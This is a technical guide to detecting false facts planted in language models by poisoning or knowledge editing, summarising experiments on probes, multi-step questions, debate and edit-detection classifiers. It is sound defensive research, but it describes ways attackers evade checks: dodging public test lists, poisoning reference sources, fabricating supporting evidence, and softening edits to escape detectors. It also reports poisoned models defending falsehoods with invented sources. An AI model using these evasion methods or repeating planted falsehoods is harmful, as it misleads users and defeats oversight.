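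The list of facts to test should start from a curated source, such as official drug labels, because facts taken from the suspect model may already include the planted one. Published collections of facts extracted from language models can help fill gaps. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes a website where anyone can search or download one such collection, extracted from GPT-5.1. A checker can see what kinds of fact it contains about a drug or a company, and add any kinds that the list lacks. The correct answers must still come from another source, because the collection includes GPT-5.1's mistakes.

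An attacker who knows which facts are on the list can falsify others. If a public list covers 5,000 of the 20,000 doses in use, testing it catches a quarter of the falsehoods planted at random, but none of those planted by someone who has read the list and avoided it. A checker can keep part of the list private and change it between tests. Adding a random sample of the remaining 15,000 doses also makes an attacker less certain which facts are safe to falsify.

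### Shortening the list of errors

To narrow down the 250 errors, a checker can ask several independently trained models the same questions. If they give the same wrong dose as the suspect model, the error is probably common in the text they all learned from. If only the suspect model gets the dose wrong, its answer deserves a closer look.

How much this comparison helps depends on how many ordinary mistakes the models share. Suppose two other models are each wrong on an unrelated 5% of the doses. Both would be right on roughly 226 of the 250 doses the suspect model gets wrong, so the list would hardly shrink. If all three models shared half of the suspect model's errors, 125 or fewer would remain. Shared training text makes the comparison useful, but if poisoned web pages reached all three developers, the models may agree on the falsehood, and the checker will cross it off.

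This works only if the models answer the same questions. In *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), models from three families chose which subjects to write encyclopedia articles about. They all started from the same subject, but only 7.3% of the subjects overlapped. If each model chose which facts to state, most facts would have nothing to be compared against.

A trusted earlier version of the model can also shorten the list. Planting a fact after that version was released must have changed the model's answer, so the checker can set aside every error that both versions make. This works best on a copy that its publisher claims not to have altered, because almost no answers should differ. It works less well after a lot of legitimate training, which can also introduce errors. If new errors were as common as between Tian and Rizoiu's two capital-of-Spain models (5.5% of questions), testing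 5,000 doses would turn up about 270, and the list would be no shorter than the original.

### Checking answers against a reference source

For 5,000 doses, an official table can supply the right answers. When a model writes free text on many subjects, software has to find the claims and look them up. Saeed and Razniewski did this for encyclopedia articles that models had written from memory:

1. A judge model (a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano) extracts up to ten claims from an article, each of which has to make sense on its own.
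2. Separate software fetches evidence using only the name of the article's subject. The article's wording therefore can't steer the search towards pages that agree with it.
3. The judge compares each claim with the evidence and marks it as supported, refuted or impossible to settle.

In articles by GPT-5-mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of claims, refuted 1.2%, and could not settle the other 30.5%. A planted falsehood about a well-documented subject should end up among the refuted claims, which are few enough for people to review. If Wikipedia doesn't mention the point, the falsehood will be among the unsettled claims, along with many true statements.

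A reported score can easily hide that third group. The screen cleared about two-thirds of the claims, but dividing the supported claims by the total of supported and refuted claims gives a score of about 98%, which makes it look as if the screen cleared nearly everything.

The refuted group also contains false alarms. Saeed and Razniewski gave a human checker 99 of the judge's verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 of each kind. The checker found only 24 refuted claims, so at least nine of the judge's 33 refutations were wrong. That error rate is tolerable if a person reviews every refutation, but not if software acts on the refutations automatically.

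Medical screens can check answers against a knowledge graph instead of articles, as Alber and colleagues did. A knowledge graph is a database of triples, such as (insulin, treats, high blood sugar). Software turns each statement in the model's answer into a triple, matches the names to entries in the graph and looks for the relationship between them. This is faster than reading articles and gives the same result every time, but it can only check the kinds of relationship that the graph records. For example, a graph of which drugs treat which diseases can't detect a dose that is ten times too high.

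The designer must also decide how to treat a triple that is missing from the graph. Flagging every missing triple catches more falsehoods, but it also flags every true statement that the graph's makers left out, including recent discoveries. Flagging only statements that contradict the graph raises fewer alarms but lets through falsehoods about anything the graph doesn't cover. For a short list of dangerous facts, it is usually better to flag every missing triple, because people can review the extra alarms.

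Ambiguous names cause errors in both kinds of screen. When Hu and colleagues identified subjects by spelling alone, their collection listed 365 members of the Eurozone. Separating things that share a name, and merging different names for the same thing, cut this to 30 (the real number is 21). When their automated judge checked triples without a short description of the subject, it marked 7.7% as false, compared with 0.5% when the description was included. A test question about "Mercury" should therefore specify the planet, the metal or the god.

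### When the reference is incomplete or false

Reference sources have large gaps. Wikipedia had no article on 43% of the subjects that the models in the *LLMpedia* study wrote about. Searching more widely fills some of these gaps but can still miss a lot. Giordano and Razniewski collected up to 20 web documents per subject for the benchmark in *Beyond Questions*, and estimated that these held 55% of the information in a set of 50 documents and 41% of the information in a set of 200. The gaps are likely to be worst for obscure subjects, where a planted falsehood is hardest for an ordinary reader to notice.

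A false reference is worse than an incomplete one, because it can make a planted fact look confirmed. An attacker who puts a false claim on many web pages may get it into both a model's training data and the search results that a checker uses to test the model. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers forging evidence, inserting documents into the collections that fact-checking systems search, and making false documents rank higher in the results. Knowledge graphs built automatically from medical papers may also be vulnerable, and *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues) investigates whether someone could corrupt them with machine-written text.

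Checking the reference itself for signs of tampering is unreliable. Giri and colleagues altered some of the documents that a question-answering system retrieves, then tested a detector that looked for suspicious phrases, contradictions and documents unlike their neighbours. It caught every document in which they had inserted an instruction to the model, but none in which they had only swapped a name or number. Each test had only about 15 altered documents, so the true detection rate for swaps could be as high as 20%, but the result makes sense because a document with one wrong number looks just like the original.

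It is safer to use two references with separate origins, such as a regulator's drug labels and a hospital formulary, and investigate wherever they disagree. Two websites that both copy from Wikipedia count as one source. The checker should also save a dated copy of each reference, so that nobody can change the reference unnoticed between tests, and compare a sample of entries by hand with the original documents.

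### Writing the list and reporting its coverage

A checker can put a test list together as follows.

1. Write down who will use the model, what they will ask it, and which false answers would hurt them most.
2. Take the facts and their correct answers from a curated source, and mark any that a second source can't confirm.
3. Name each subject unambiguously, then write about five questions for each fact. Include another name for the subject and, where it makes sense, a question in the reverse direction. Repeat them in every language that users will speak to the model.
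4. Put the questions to a trusted model of similar ability first. This reveals badly written questions and gives an ordinary error rate to compare with.
5. Test the suspect model, and record a fact as wrong if any of its wordings gets a false answer. Review the errors that other models or an earlier version don't share first, but don't discard the rest.
6. Ask a random sample of questions from outside the list, and use 3/n to put a limit on wider tampering.

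The limit of 3/n applies only if the checker can rule out tampering for every error in the random sample. If tampering remains possible for one error, the limit rises to 4.7/n, and for two it is 6.3/n. A wrong answer alone is not enough to rule out tampering, so a cautious checker will often have to report one of the higher limits.

For the list itself, the chance of catching a planted fact is a product:

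P(caught) = P(on the list) × P(a question brings it out) × P(the reference exposes it)

If the questions bring out 90% of planted doses and the reference can settle 4,800 of the 5,000 doses on the list, the test would catch about 86% of the falsehoods planted among those 5,000. The chance that an altered fact is on the list at all can't be reliably estimated, because the attacker chooses which fact to alter. A report should therefore state that the 86% applies only to facts on the list, explain where the 90% came from, and never present the result as the chance that the whole model is clean.

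For the hospital's model, the statement of coverage might read: "We tested 5,000 adult doses in five English wordings each. We could not confirm 200 of these doses from our reference, so we count them as untested. Pharmacists reviewed all 240 errors among the rest. We did not test children's doses, other languages or questions asked late in a long conversation."

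## Questioning the model about a suspect fact

When a test list turns up a suspect answer, a checker can question the model about that fact in six steps. In this example, the fact is Australia's capital and the suspected falsehood is Sydney. Every step has exceptions, but the table shows how a model usually responds when someone has edited the fact directly, when the model has learned the falsehood from many false documents, and when nobody has tampered with the fact.

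| Step | Example | Edited fact | Fact learned from false documents | Untouched fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct probe | What is the capital of Australia? | False | False | True |
| Rewordings | Write one sentence about Australia's capital. | Mostly false | Mostly false, but can depend on the wording | True |
| Reversed question | Canberra is the capital of which country? | Often still "Australia" | Often still "Australia" | "Australia" |
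| Multi-step question | Is Australia's capital on the coast? | Mixed | Mixed, more often false if the model names the capital first | Mostly true, with some ordinary errors |
| Practical task | Plan a week of visits to embassies in Australia. | Mostly true | Often false | True |
| Challenge | Are you sure? Official sources say otherwise. | Often gives way | Usually defends the falsehood, unless it is absurd | Usually stays true |

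The checker should start a new conversation for each question, so that the model doesn't stick to its previous answer. They should also ask the same questions about a few similar facts that nobody suspects. If the suspect fact is a country's capital, Canada, Turkey and Brazil make good controls, because the largest city in each isn't the capital. A model that also names Toronto and Istanbul as capitals is probably just weak at geography.

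### Direct probes, rewordings and reversals

Whether a checker detects a planted fact can depend on how they word the question and score the reply. Tian and Rizoiu trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on false capitals for 12 countries, showing it each falsehood 128 times. When they asked for the name of each capital and counted only bare city names as answers, they found one of the 12 false capitals. They found six in the same replies when they also counted full sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When they asked for one factual sentence instead, the model gave 11.

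Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the same falsehoods, did the opposite. It named the false city for 11 of the 12 countries, but all 12 of its sentences about the capitals were true. A checker should therefore ask for both a short answer and a full sentence, and a person should read the replies if there are few enough.

A model can give the true answer a higher probability than the false one and still write the false one, so comparing the probabilities can't replace reading its replies. In 10 of Llama's 17 false replies, the true capital had the higher probability. The reverse, a true reply when the false capital had the higher probability, never happened in any of the three models tested this way.

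True-or-false questions can miss a planted fact completely. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to predict only the false capital in each sentence, not the other words. The model then gave the false capital on all 55 direct prompts, including 11 that stated the correct capital. Yet it rejected all 11 false statements when asked whether they were true. It also correctly answered nine of 11 multiple-choice questions and 10 of 11 reversed questions.

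A correct answer to the reversed question therefore doesn't rule out tampering either, but it can expose a contradiction. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital but also identifies Canberra as the capital of Australia, it still has the true fact in one direction, as it would after a one-way edit. This check only works for well-known facts. GPT-4.1 could rarely reverse its own statements about who was married to whom, even though nobody had tampered with those facts.

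### Multi-step questions

Researchers who develop editing methods created most of the tests for related facts, because they wanted to know whether an edit had really taken hold. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark of 5,000 edits, each with questions about other facts that should change or stay the same. One example gives the musician Prince a new sibling and then checks six things:

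1. **Logic.** The new sibling should now have Prince as a sibling.
2. **Facts about the new object.** The professions of Prince's siblings should now include the new sibling's.
3. **Indirect mentions of the subject.** The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records should change too, because Prince founded it.
4. **Other names.** The edit should also apply to Prince's full name.
5. **Other correct answers.** Tyka Nelson should still be his sister.
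6. **Other relations.** His mother should stay the same.

Larger models handled these consequences better, and edits to famous subjects caused more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any method that changed the weights.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested longer chains. If an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. Their main dataset has 9,218 questions like this, with two to four steps each. After they edited GPT-J with ROME, the model recalled 88.3% of the edited facts but gave the right new answer to only 7.4% of the multi-step questions. It got credit for a question if it answered any one of three wordings correctly. Prompting the model to write out its reasoning raised the score to 19.9%.

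This test counted any answer except the new one as wrong, so a failure doesn't mean that the model went back to the true answer. Failures are also common when no fact has been edited. Before any editing, GPT-J answered only 40.5% of the multi-step questions correctly, even though Zhong and colleagues had kept only chains in which it knew every fact. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that performance falls further as steps are added. Two steps are enough for most checks, because longer chains produce more of these ordinary errors.

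Edits made with newer methods still don't carry over to all related questions. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for AlphaEdit on 100 edits to popular subjects from RippleEdits. The edits carried over to the subject's other names every time, to facts about the new object 48% of the time and to logical consequences 21% of the time. They never carried over to questions that mentioned the subject indirectly. MEMIT and the new method *SUIT* proposes also scored zero on those questions.

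For Australia, an indirect question would be "What is the capital of the country that contains the Great Barrier Reef?" An edited model may well answer Canberra, which contradicts its answer to the direct question. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) includes 240 questions that use the edited fact in the first step and 359 that use it in the second. A checker should write questions of both kinds.

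Whether the model reasons before it answers also matters. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) again found that malicious edits succeed far more often on the fact itself than in multi-step questions, with a wider gap in smaller models. But when Ye and colleagues tested recent chat models that could reason before answering, a direct edit often passed the multi-step questions.

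Tian and Rizoiu found that a poisoned model's answers can depend on how the question is asked. They asked three poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B about the currency or continent of various countries' capitals. When they asked for the answer alone, only one of 231 replies matched the false capital. When they asked the model to name the capital first, 63 did. One model correctly gave Chile's currency as the Chilean peso, but when it had to name the capital first, it wrote Berlin and then the euro. Only four of the prompts met the researchers' stricter conditions, such as the model knowing the right currency for the false city, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but asking each question both ways takes very little work.

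Some published questions are too easy to be useful. *PropMEND* reports that in 31.9% of the RippleEdits questions about consequences, the answer appears word for word in the edit. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) found that in 1,852 cases from the 3,000-question version of *MQuAKE*, the final answer was the edited object. A model that says "Sydney" whenever Australia comes up would get such questions right without reasoning from the false fact. The question "Is Australia's capital on the coast?" avoids this problem because neither city's name is the answer.

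### Practical tasks

Slocum and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of how far planted facts spread into a model's work. They sorted their 24 false facts into four classes by how believable they were:

- events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025;
- events that the training data covers, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to LIV Golf in 2022;
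- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane from the air;
- blatant errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

They planted each fact in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways: by stating it in the system prompt, by editing it in with AlphaEdit, and by fine-tuning the model on synthetic documents. For the system prompt, they used the most effective of 20 prompts that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. They then gave Llama indirect tasks, such as the smart-oven code and the bakery budget, and another model judged whether each response fitted the truth or the falsehood.

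The system prompts, like synthetic documents but unlike AlphaEdit, made the model use the false fact in these tasks, except when the fact was blatantly wrong. One false fact was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to improve a trading algorithm, the model trained on synthetic documents included this theory in its plan and cited the invented researcher credited with discovering it. The model edited with AlphaEdit mentioned Fibonacci levels, which real traders use, but not the false theory.

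The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which is designed to replace one short object with another. Slocum and colleagues had to break each story of several paragraphs into single-sentence edits, many with long, awkward subjects. A simple edit, such as changing a country's capital, may spread further than theirs did.

How an attacker writes the training text probably matters more than whether they use editing or training. Slocum and colleagues found that a model trained on rewordings of a single description did about as well on direct questions as one trained on varied documents, but much worse on the indirect tasks. An attack that repeats one sentence thousands of times may therefore look like an edit at this step. The model trained on varied documents, all in English, gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

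A practical task is useful when its output includes something definite to check, such as a temperature in a program or a city in an itinerary. Slocum and colleagues' judge skipped responses that didn't clearly fit either version of the fact. A checker should count such responses separately, because a response that avoids the subject isn't a pass.

### A game that depends on the capital

Practical tasks are hard to score precisely, so Tian and Rizoiu built a game in which a fixed rule turns the model's answers into a choice. Each board has eight city cards, including a country's true capital and the false capital given in the training text. The model never sees the board. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the country's capital is one of four named cities, and software picks the card that best fits the answers.

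Every card has its own pattern of seven correct answers, and any two patterns differ in exactly four places. If the model gets one answer wrong, the pattern for the true capital is still the closest, so the software picks it. The software can choose the false card over the true one only if at least three of the four answers that distinguish them match the false card, or two if the tie-break favors it.

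The researchers trained eight models, adding 1,000 false statements about each chosen capital, and gave matched controls 1,000 true ones instead. Direct probes compared the probability of the false capital with that of the true one. Here are four of the models, averaged over five training runs:

| Model | Direct probes favouring the false capital (%) | False card, control (%) | False card, poisoned (%) | True card, control (%) | True card, poisoned (%) |
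|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |

When probed directly, all eight models favoured the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases, but their false choices in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Someone who tested these models only with the game might conclude that they were nearly clean.

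Part of this gap comes from the game's error correction. In the smallest model, the answer to a single question that distinguished the two capitals favoured the false one on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for truthfully trained models. If the four answers were independent, at least three would favour the falsehood about 21% of the time in the poisoned model and 6% to 7% in the others. This rough calculation ignores ties and the other six cards, but its results are close to the game's 21.3% and 6.9%.

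The rest of the gap comes from the form of the question. When the same model had to choose among all eight cities directly, it still chose the false capital 94.5% of the time. The big drop came when the model was instead asked whether the capital was in a group of four. The game shows that a falsehood can determine most answers to one kind of question and barely affect answers to another, but it doesn't prove that models generally ignore false facts when making decisions.

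Poisoning also caused errors with no obvious link to the false capital. Gemma picked the true card 26.4 points less often than its control but the false card only 10.3 points more often, so most of the lost choices went to some third city. This can happen when some of the model's answers fit Paris, others fit Berlin, and the mixture is closest to the pattern for Madrid. Some of Gemma's loss was probably general damage, though, because in a smaller experiment it also got worse at questions that had the same answer whichever capital it favoured. A checker who sees strange errors about a suspect subject should keep asking questions, even if none of the errors is the expected falsehood.

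The training text was heavily poisoned. False statements made up about 35% of it for the two smallest models, far more than an outside attacker could expect to insert.

### Why to record the margin as well as the verdict

A fact can pass the direct probe after poisoning has nearly reversed it. With 500 false statements per capital, the two smallest models each still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. A checker who recorded only pass or fail would have cleared those capitals. Yet they accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smaller model's correct choice turned into the false capital, and for 12 of 18 in the larger model. Between two truthfully trained models, this change occurred on only about three boards at the smaller size and 1.5 at the larger.

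The margin shows what the verdict hides. It compares the average log probability per token of the two answers:

margin = (1/n₁) log P(false answer) − (1/n₂) log P(true answer)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tokens in the false and true answers, and the logarithms are natural, so the margin is in nats per token. A negative margin means that the model gives the true answer a higher per-token probability than the false one. For the capitals that passed in the smaller model, the margin moved from −18.4 to −0.15, so the true answer went from about 98 million times as probable per token as the false one to about 1.16 times. For the capitals that failed, the margin moved from −16.4 to +0.30. The two groups changed by almost the same amount and ended close to zero, on opposite sides.

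A checker can compare margins across similar facts without a matched control, as long as the service returns output probabilities. If Canada, Turkey and Brazil have margins around −18 and Australia has −0.15, the checker should treat Australia as suspect even though it passed. Obscure facts naturally have margins near zero, so the comparison facts should be about as well known as the suspect one.

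The margin doesn't predict how much harm a planted fact will do. Tian and Rizoiu tested whether countries with larger margins also had more changed choices in the game, and the correlation ranged from −0.63 to +0.77 across training runs. With only 11 countries per run, the test could have missed a weak correlation.

### When the story outlives the number

Many real-world falsehoods are stories with several details, and a question about one detail can miss the rest. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action of various kinds against 183 people, but had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

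Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 passages from these posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens. They trained control models on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. They then gave each model 12 prompts, such as requests for a summary or a public briefing. Ten of the prompts didn't mention arson. Each condition had three training runs, which produced 36 answers in total.

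In 15 of 36 answers, the models trained on the false posts said that police had arrested people for arson, compared with three after corrected posts and one after neutral text. Only seven of those 15 answers gave the false figure of 183, while others gave 13, 18 or 133. A search for 183 would therefore have missed eight of the 15.

The researchers varied the number and the wording in the posts separately to find out which led the models to learn the story. Passages with the phrase "arrests for arson" led to arrest claims in 58.3% of responses when the passages gave the correct count of 24, and in 66.7% when they gave 183. Passages that gave 183 but described charges correctly led to no arrest claims, although the models repeated the figure in 41.7% of responses. The percentages are rough because each version had only 12 responses, but the difference between the effects of wording and number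 is clear.

Continued training can also make models repeat a false number less often without removing its effect. In a separate test, the models gave a count of charges, and a fixed rule checked whether it exceeded 50 or 100. Between two points in training, replies giving exactly the false number, 183, fell from 22 of 48 to three, while wrong outcomes rose from 78 of 96 to 86. Many replies gave 133 instead, which also exceeds both limits. Neutral training also led to 68 wrong outcomes, so the posts explain only some of the errors.

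For a suspect story, the checker should list its claims (who, what, how many, and why) and mark every answer against each one. The prompts should be open, such as "Write a short news brief about the police update", and shouldn't include the correct account, which can hide the false claims. When the researchers explained the difference between charges and other legal action in the prompt, the arrest claims disappeared from all 12 answers, although some still got the number of charges wrong.

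### Challenge and debate

If the model gives the false answer, the checker can challenge it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* uses a simple script that asks the model whether it is sure, tells it that authoritative sources disagree, and then checks whether it still asserts the falsehood. The paper also includes questions that assume the truth, so the model has to contradict the question to maintain the false fact. An example would be "Why did Australia choose Canberra as its capital?"

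Slocum and colleagues pressed their models harder. They told each model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should reason from first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the false fact. They also had a second model argue against it over four turns, pointing out contradictions. The models mostly abandoned facts planted with AlphaEdit or a system prompt but kept most of those learned from documents.

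For example, an edited model and a document-trained model were both taught that Kansas voters had narrowly passed an amendment in 2022 removing abortion rights from the state constitution, when voters had rejected it. When told about the fine-tuning, the edited model gave the true result, but the document-trained model repeated the false one. In the debate, the document-trained model explained away each objection with invented details about turnout in rural counties.

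Blatant falsehoods were the exception. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Telling it that another model had written the text sometimes made it more likely to find the error. A checker can easily try this by pasting the suspect answer into a new conversation and attributing it to someone else.

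Asking a document-trained model to think longer hardly helps expose a planted fact. Slocum and colleagues planted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens while telling it to look for contradictions. None of four ways of lengthening the reasoning consistently reduced the false answers. The model switched sides partway through in at most 10% of cases, and on the more plausible facts it usually switched from the truth to the falsehood. Larger models were no more likely than small ones to reject the false facts. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning doesn't reward models for questioning what they already believe, which could change in future models.

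A simple edit is much easier to expose when the model has to reason before answering. Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, edited models to misstate the documented positions of 261 public figures, for example by making a politician who supports higher taxes on the wealthy appear to oppose them. After a ROME edit, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the false position in 94.5% of multiple-choice questions, but in only 33.0% when it had to analyse the evidence first. When the edit was made by fine-tuning a single layer instead, the figure fell from 81.7% to 9.1%. An ordinary challenge worked less well against the ROME edit, lowering the model's score for sticking to the false position only from 0.99 to 0.91 on a scale of 0 to 2.

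Edited models also tended either to give no evidence for the false position or to give evidence against it. One stated that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to own guns, then described her work on a bill to ban assault weapons. A checker should therefore ask the model for reasons and see whether they support its answer.

An attacker can fix this weakness. Cao and colleagues asked the edited model to make up supporting evidence, then edited it again to give the false position and the evidence together. The model then kept to the false position in 73.1% of the questions that required analysis before an answer. Its evidence was often fabricated, such as promises from a 2016 presidential campaign that Harris never ran, so checking the cited sources can expose the edit. Unedited models also invent sources, so a fabricated source is a reason to look further rather than proof of an edit.

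Asking about the same person's other positions may be more reliable. Before editing, Llama scored 1.73 out of 2 for stating these correctly and supporting them with evidence. It scored 0.08 after an ordinary ROME edit and 0.29 after an edit with the improved version. An attacker who has made one false position convincing has therefore probably damaged the model's answers about the person's other positions.

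A model's response to a challenge is weaker evidence if the checker supplies a document. When Slocum and colleagues gave their document-trained models a web search result containing the true account, false answers dropped sharply. But a search result containing the false account moved the original model about as far the other way, so a changed answer shows mainly that the model tends to follow the documents it is given. For the same reason, a checker should also challenge the control facts, insisting just as firmly that Canada's capital is Toronto. If the model changes that answer too, its change of answer about Sydney means little.

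A checker who has no particular fact in mind can ask the model whether it holds any surprising beliefs. Slocum and colleagues' models, which were trained on synthetic documents, often named the planted fact in response. This probably worked because the documents described the fact as surprising far more often than ordinary web text would. The question is worth asking, but an attacker can remove such words from the documents, so an unremarkable answer is not evidence that the model is clean.

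## Reading the model's confidence and internal activations

A checker who has a list of suspect facts, and can see the model's output probabilities or run its weights, can examine the numbers behind each answer. An edit detector tests whether someone edited the fact, while a truth probe, which is a linear probe trained on true and false statements, tests whether the model represents the claim as true. Neither can replace the other, because some edits are correct and some falsehoods come from ordinary training.

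### Training a classifier to recognise edits

The method in *Has this Fact been Edited?* prompts the model for a fact, records some of the numbers the model computes while answering, and passes them to a classifier that labels the fact as edited or unedited.

To create examples, the researchers edited two open models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN, using facts from CounterFact and from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. This gave 16 combinations of model, method and dataset, with 1,000 attempted edits in each. They kept only the edits that made the new object the most probable answer to a reworded prompt. The detection tests also used reworded prompts, since a checker won't know the attacker's wording.

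For each fact, the researchers recorded two kinds of evidence:

- the hidden state of the prompt's last token at the last layer, where information about the subject and the relation comes together;
- the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token.

Their classifier was AdaBoost, which trains a series of small decision trees. Each tree sorts facts by simple tests on the numbers, such as whether the highest probability exceeds 0.8. Facts that one tree gets wrong count for more when the next tree is trained. The trees' votes are then combined, with a tree of error rate ε given a weight of ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is zero for a tree that is right only half the time.

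The smallest of the 16 sets had 127 successful edits. The researchers therefore trained every classifier on 126 examples, 63 edited and 63 unedited, and tested it on other facts. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged facts that are edited) with recall (the share of edited facts that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| F1 with both kinds of evidence (%) | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT2-XL, zsRE | GPT2-XL, CounterFact |
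|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |

The lower scores are worse than they look. If half the facts in a test are edited, a classifier that flags every fact has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 66.7%. Three of the scores in the table are below that. On such a balanced test, the false-alarm rate follows from the other two figures:

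false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For ROME edits to GPT-J with zsRE facts, precision was 98.6% and recall 97.4%, so the classifier wrongly flagged about 1.4% of untouched facts. For MALMEN with CounterFact, precision and recall were both 62.0%, and the classifier wrongly flagged 38% of untouched facts. Such differences matter a great deal when nearly all the facts being checked are untouched.

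As a control, the researchers trained classifiers on the same facts in the unedited models. These classifiers scored between 46.2% and 49.8%, about as well as guessing, so the higher scores came from the editing rather than from a difference between the two groups of facts.

### Why high confidence gives some edits away

"Canberra" is the obvious next word after "The capital of Australia is", but "a" and "located" are also reasonable, and a model trained on varied text gives them some probability. Someone editing the model with ROME looks for a change that makes one chosen word as probable as possible. The edited model can therefore give "Sydney" a much higher probability than the original model gave "Canberra".

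The researchers compared the ten highest next-token probabilities for edited and untouched facts in GPT-J. For edited facts, ROME and MEND raised these probabilities most, followed by MEMIT and then MALMEN. MEND also raised them for untouched facts, which makes its edits harder to pick out. The researchers suggest this is because MEND and MALMEN mainly change the last few layers, while ROME and MEMIT change middle layers and mostly affect the fact they target.

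Output probabilities were more reliable evidence than hidden states. Using probabilities alone, the classifier scored at least 65.2% in every combination. Hidden states alone worked well for ROME, with scores from 86.0% to 96.8%, but did no better than guessing for MALMEN edits with zsRE facts. Adding hidden states to the probabilities sometimes lowered the score. For MEND edits to GPT2-XL with CounterFact, the classifier scored 73.0% with probabilities alone and 53.6% with both. At the 73.0% score, it caught 91.5% of the edits but also flagged about 59% of the untouched facts.

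High confidence doesn't prove that someone edited a fact, because models are also very confident about some facts they have seen thousands of times. An attacker could also stop strengthening an edit once the false answer is about as probable as the true one used to be. The experiments used each editing method's default settings, so they didn't test the classifier against someone trying to evade it.

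### Using the classifier on a model with unknown edits

The classifier needs examples of edited facts, but someone checking a suspect model doesn't know which facts were edited. The checker can instead make edits in another copy of the same original model, train the classifier on those, and apply it to the suspect model. The researchers tried this with instruction-tuned versions of GPT-J and GPT2-XL, using different facts for training and testing. Scores were about the same as when training and testing used the same model. For ROME edits to GPT2-XL with zsRE facts, F1 was 95%, compared with 96.6% for the same-model test.

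Detection was less reliable when the dataset changed as well. A checker will usually be looking for edits to facts outside the training data, so the researchers trained on zsRE and tested on CounterFact, and the other way round. F1 scores stayed between 82.7% and 90.8% for ROME edits and between 70.4% and 76.8% for MEMIT edits. For MALMEN edits, the classifier trained on zsRE scored 25.9% on CounterFact in GPT-J and 6.8% in GPT2-XL. On a balanced test, an F1 of 6.8% means the classifier caught at most 7% of the edits. The researchers think MALMEN's changes are so slight that they look different from one dataset to the next.

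In all these tests, the classifier was trained and tested on edits made with the same method, but a real checker may not know which method was used. In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a similar classifier that again detected ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy, but they report that such detectors need separate training for each method and generalise poorly to new ones.

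A checker who wants to use this approach on a downloaded model could proceed as follows.

1. Identify the original model it came from, and download a trusted copy.
2. Make about a hundred edits in that copy with each method an attacker might plausibly use.
3. Record next-token probabilities for reworded prompts about the edited facts and about an equal number of untouched ones, then train the classifier. Fifty examples may be nearly enough. For MEMIT edits to GPT-J, F1 rose only from 85.4% with 50 examples to 87.2% with 300.
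4. Test it on facts from a different source, on edits by a method left out of the training, and on a clean fine-tuned version of the same original.
5. Apply it to the suspect facts, and investigate the ones it flags by other means.

The fourth step shows how far to trust a negative result. If the classifier misses most edits made by the method left out, a negative result can't rule out editing by a method the checker hasn't thought of. A negative result is also weak evidence about whether falsehoods were planted by fine-tuning on documents, a case that *Has this Fact been Edited?* leaves to future work.

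### Tests on newer models

GPT2-XL dates from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021, and newer work has not done much to replace them. Mao and colleagues used much more recent models in other experiments, but their detection results are also for GPT2-XL.

The confidence signal does appear in at least one newer model, although the false facts were in the prompt, not the weights. In *How to Make LLMs Forget*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3.1 8B each of 2,000 CounterFact questions twice, once alone and once after a hidden passage that stated a false answer and gave examples of how to use it. A simple classifier given only the ten highest next-token probabilities distinguished the two cases with an F1 of 83.0%. Its precision of 80.2% and recall of 86.1% imply a false-alarm rate of about 21%.

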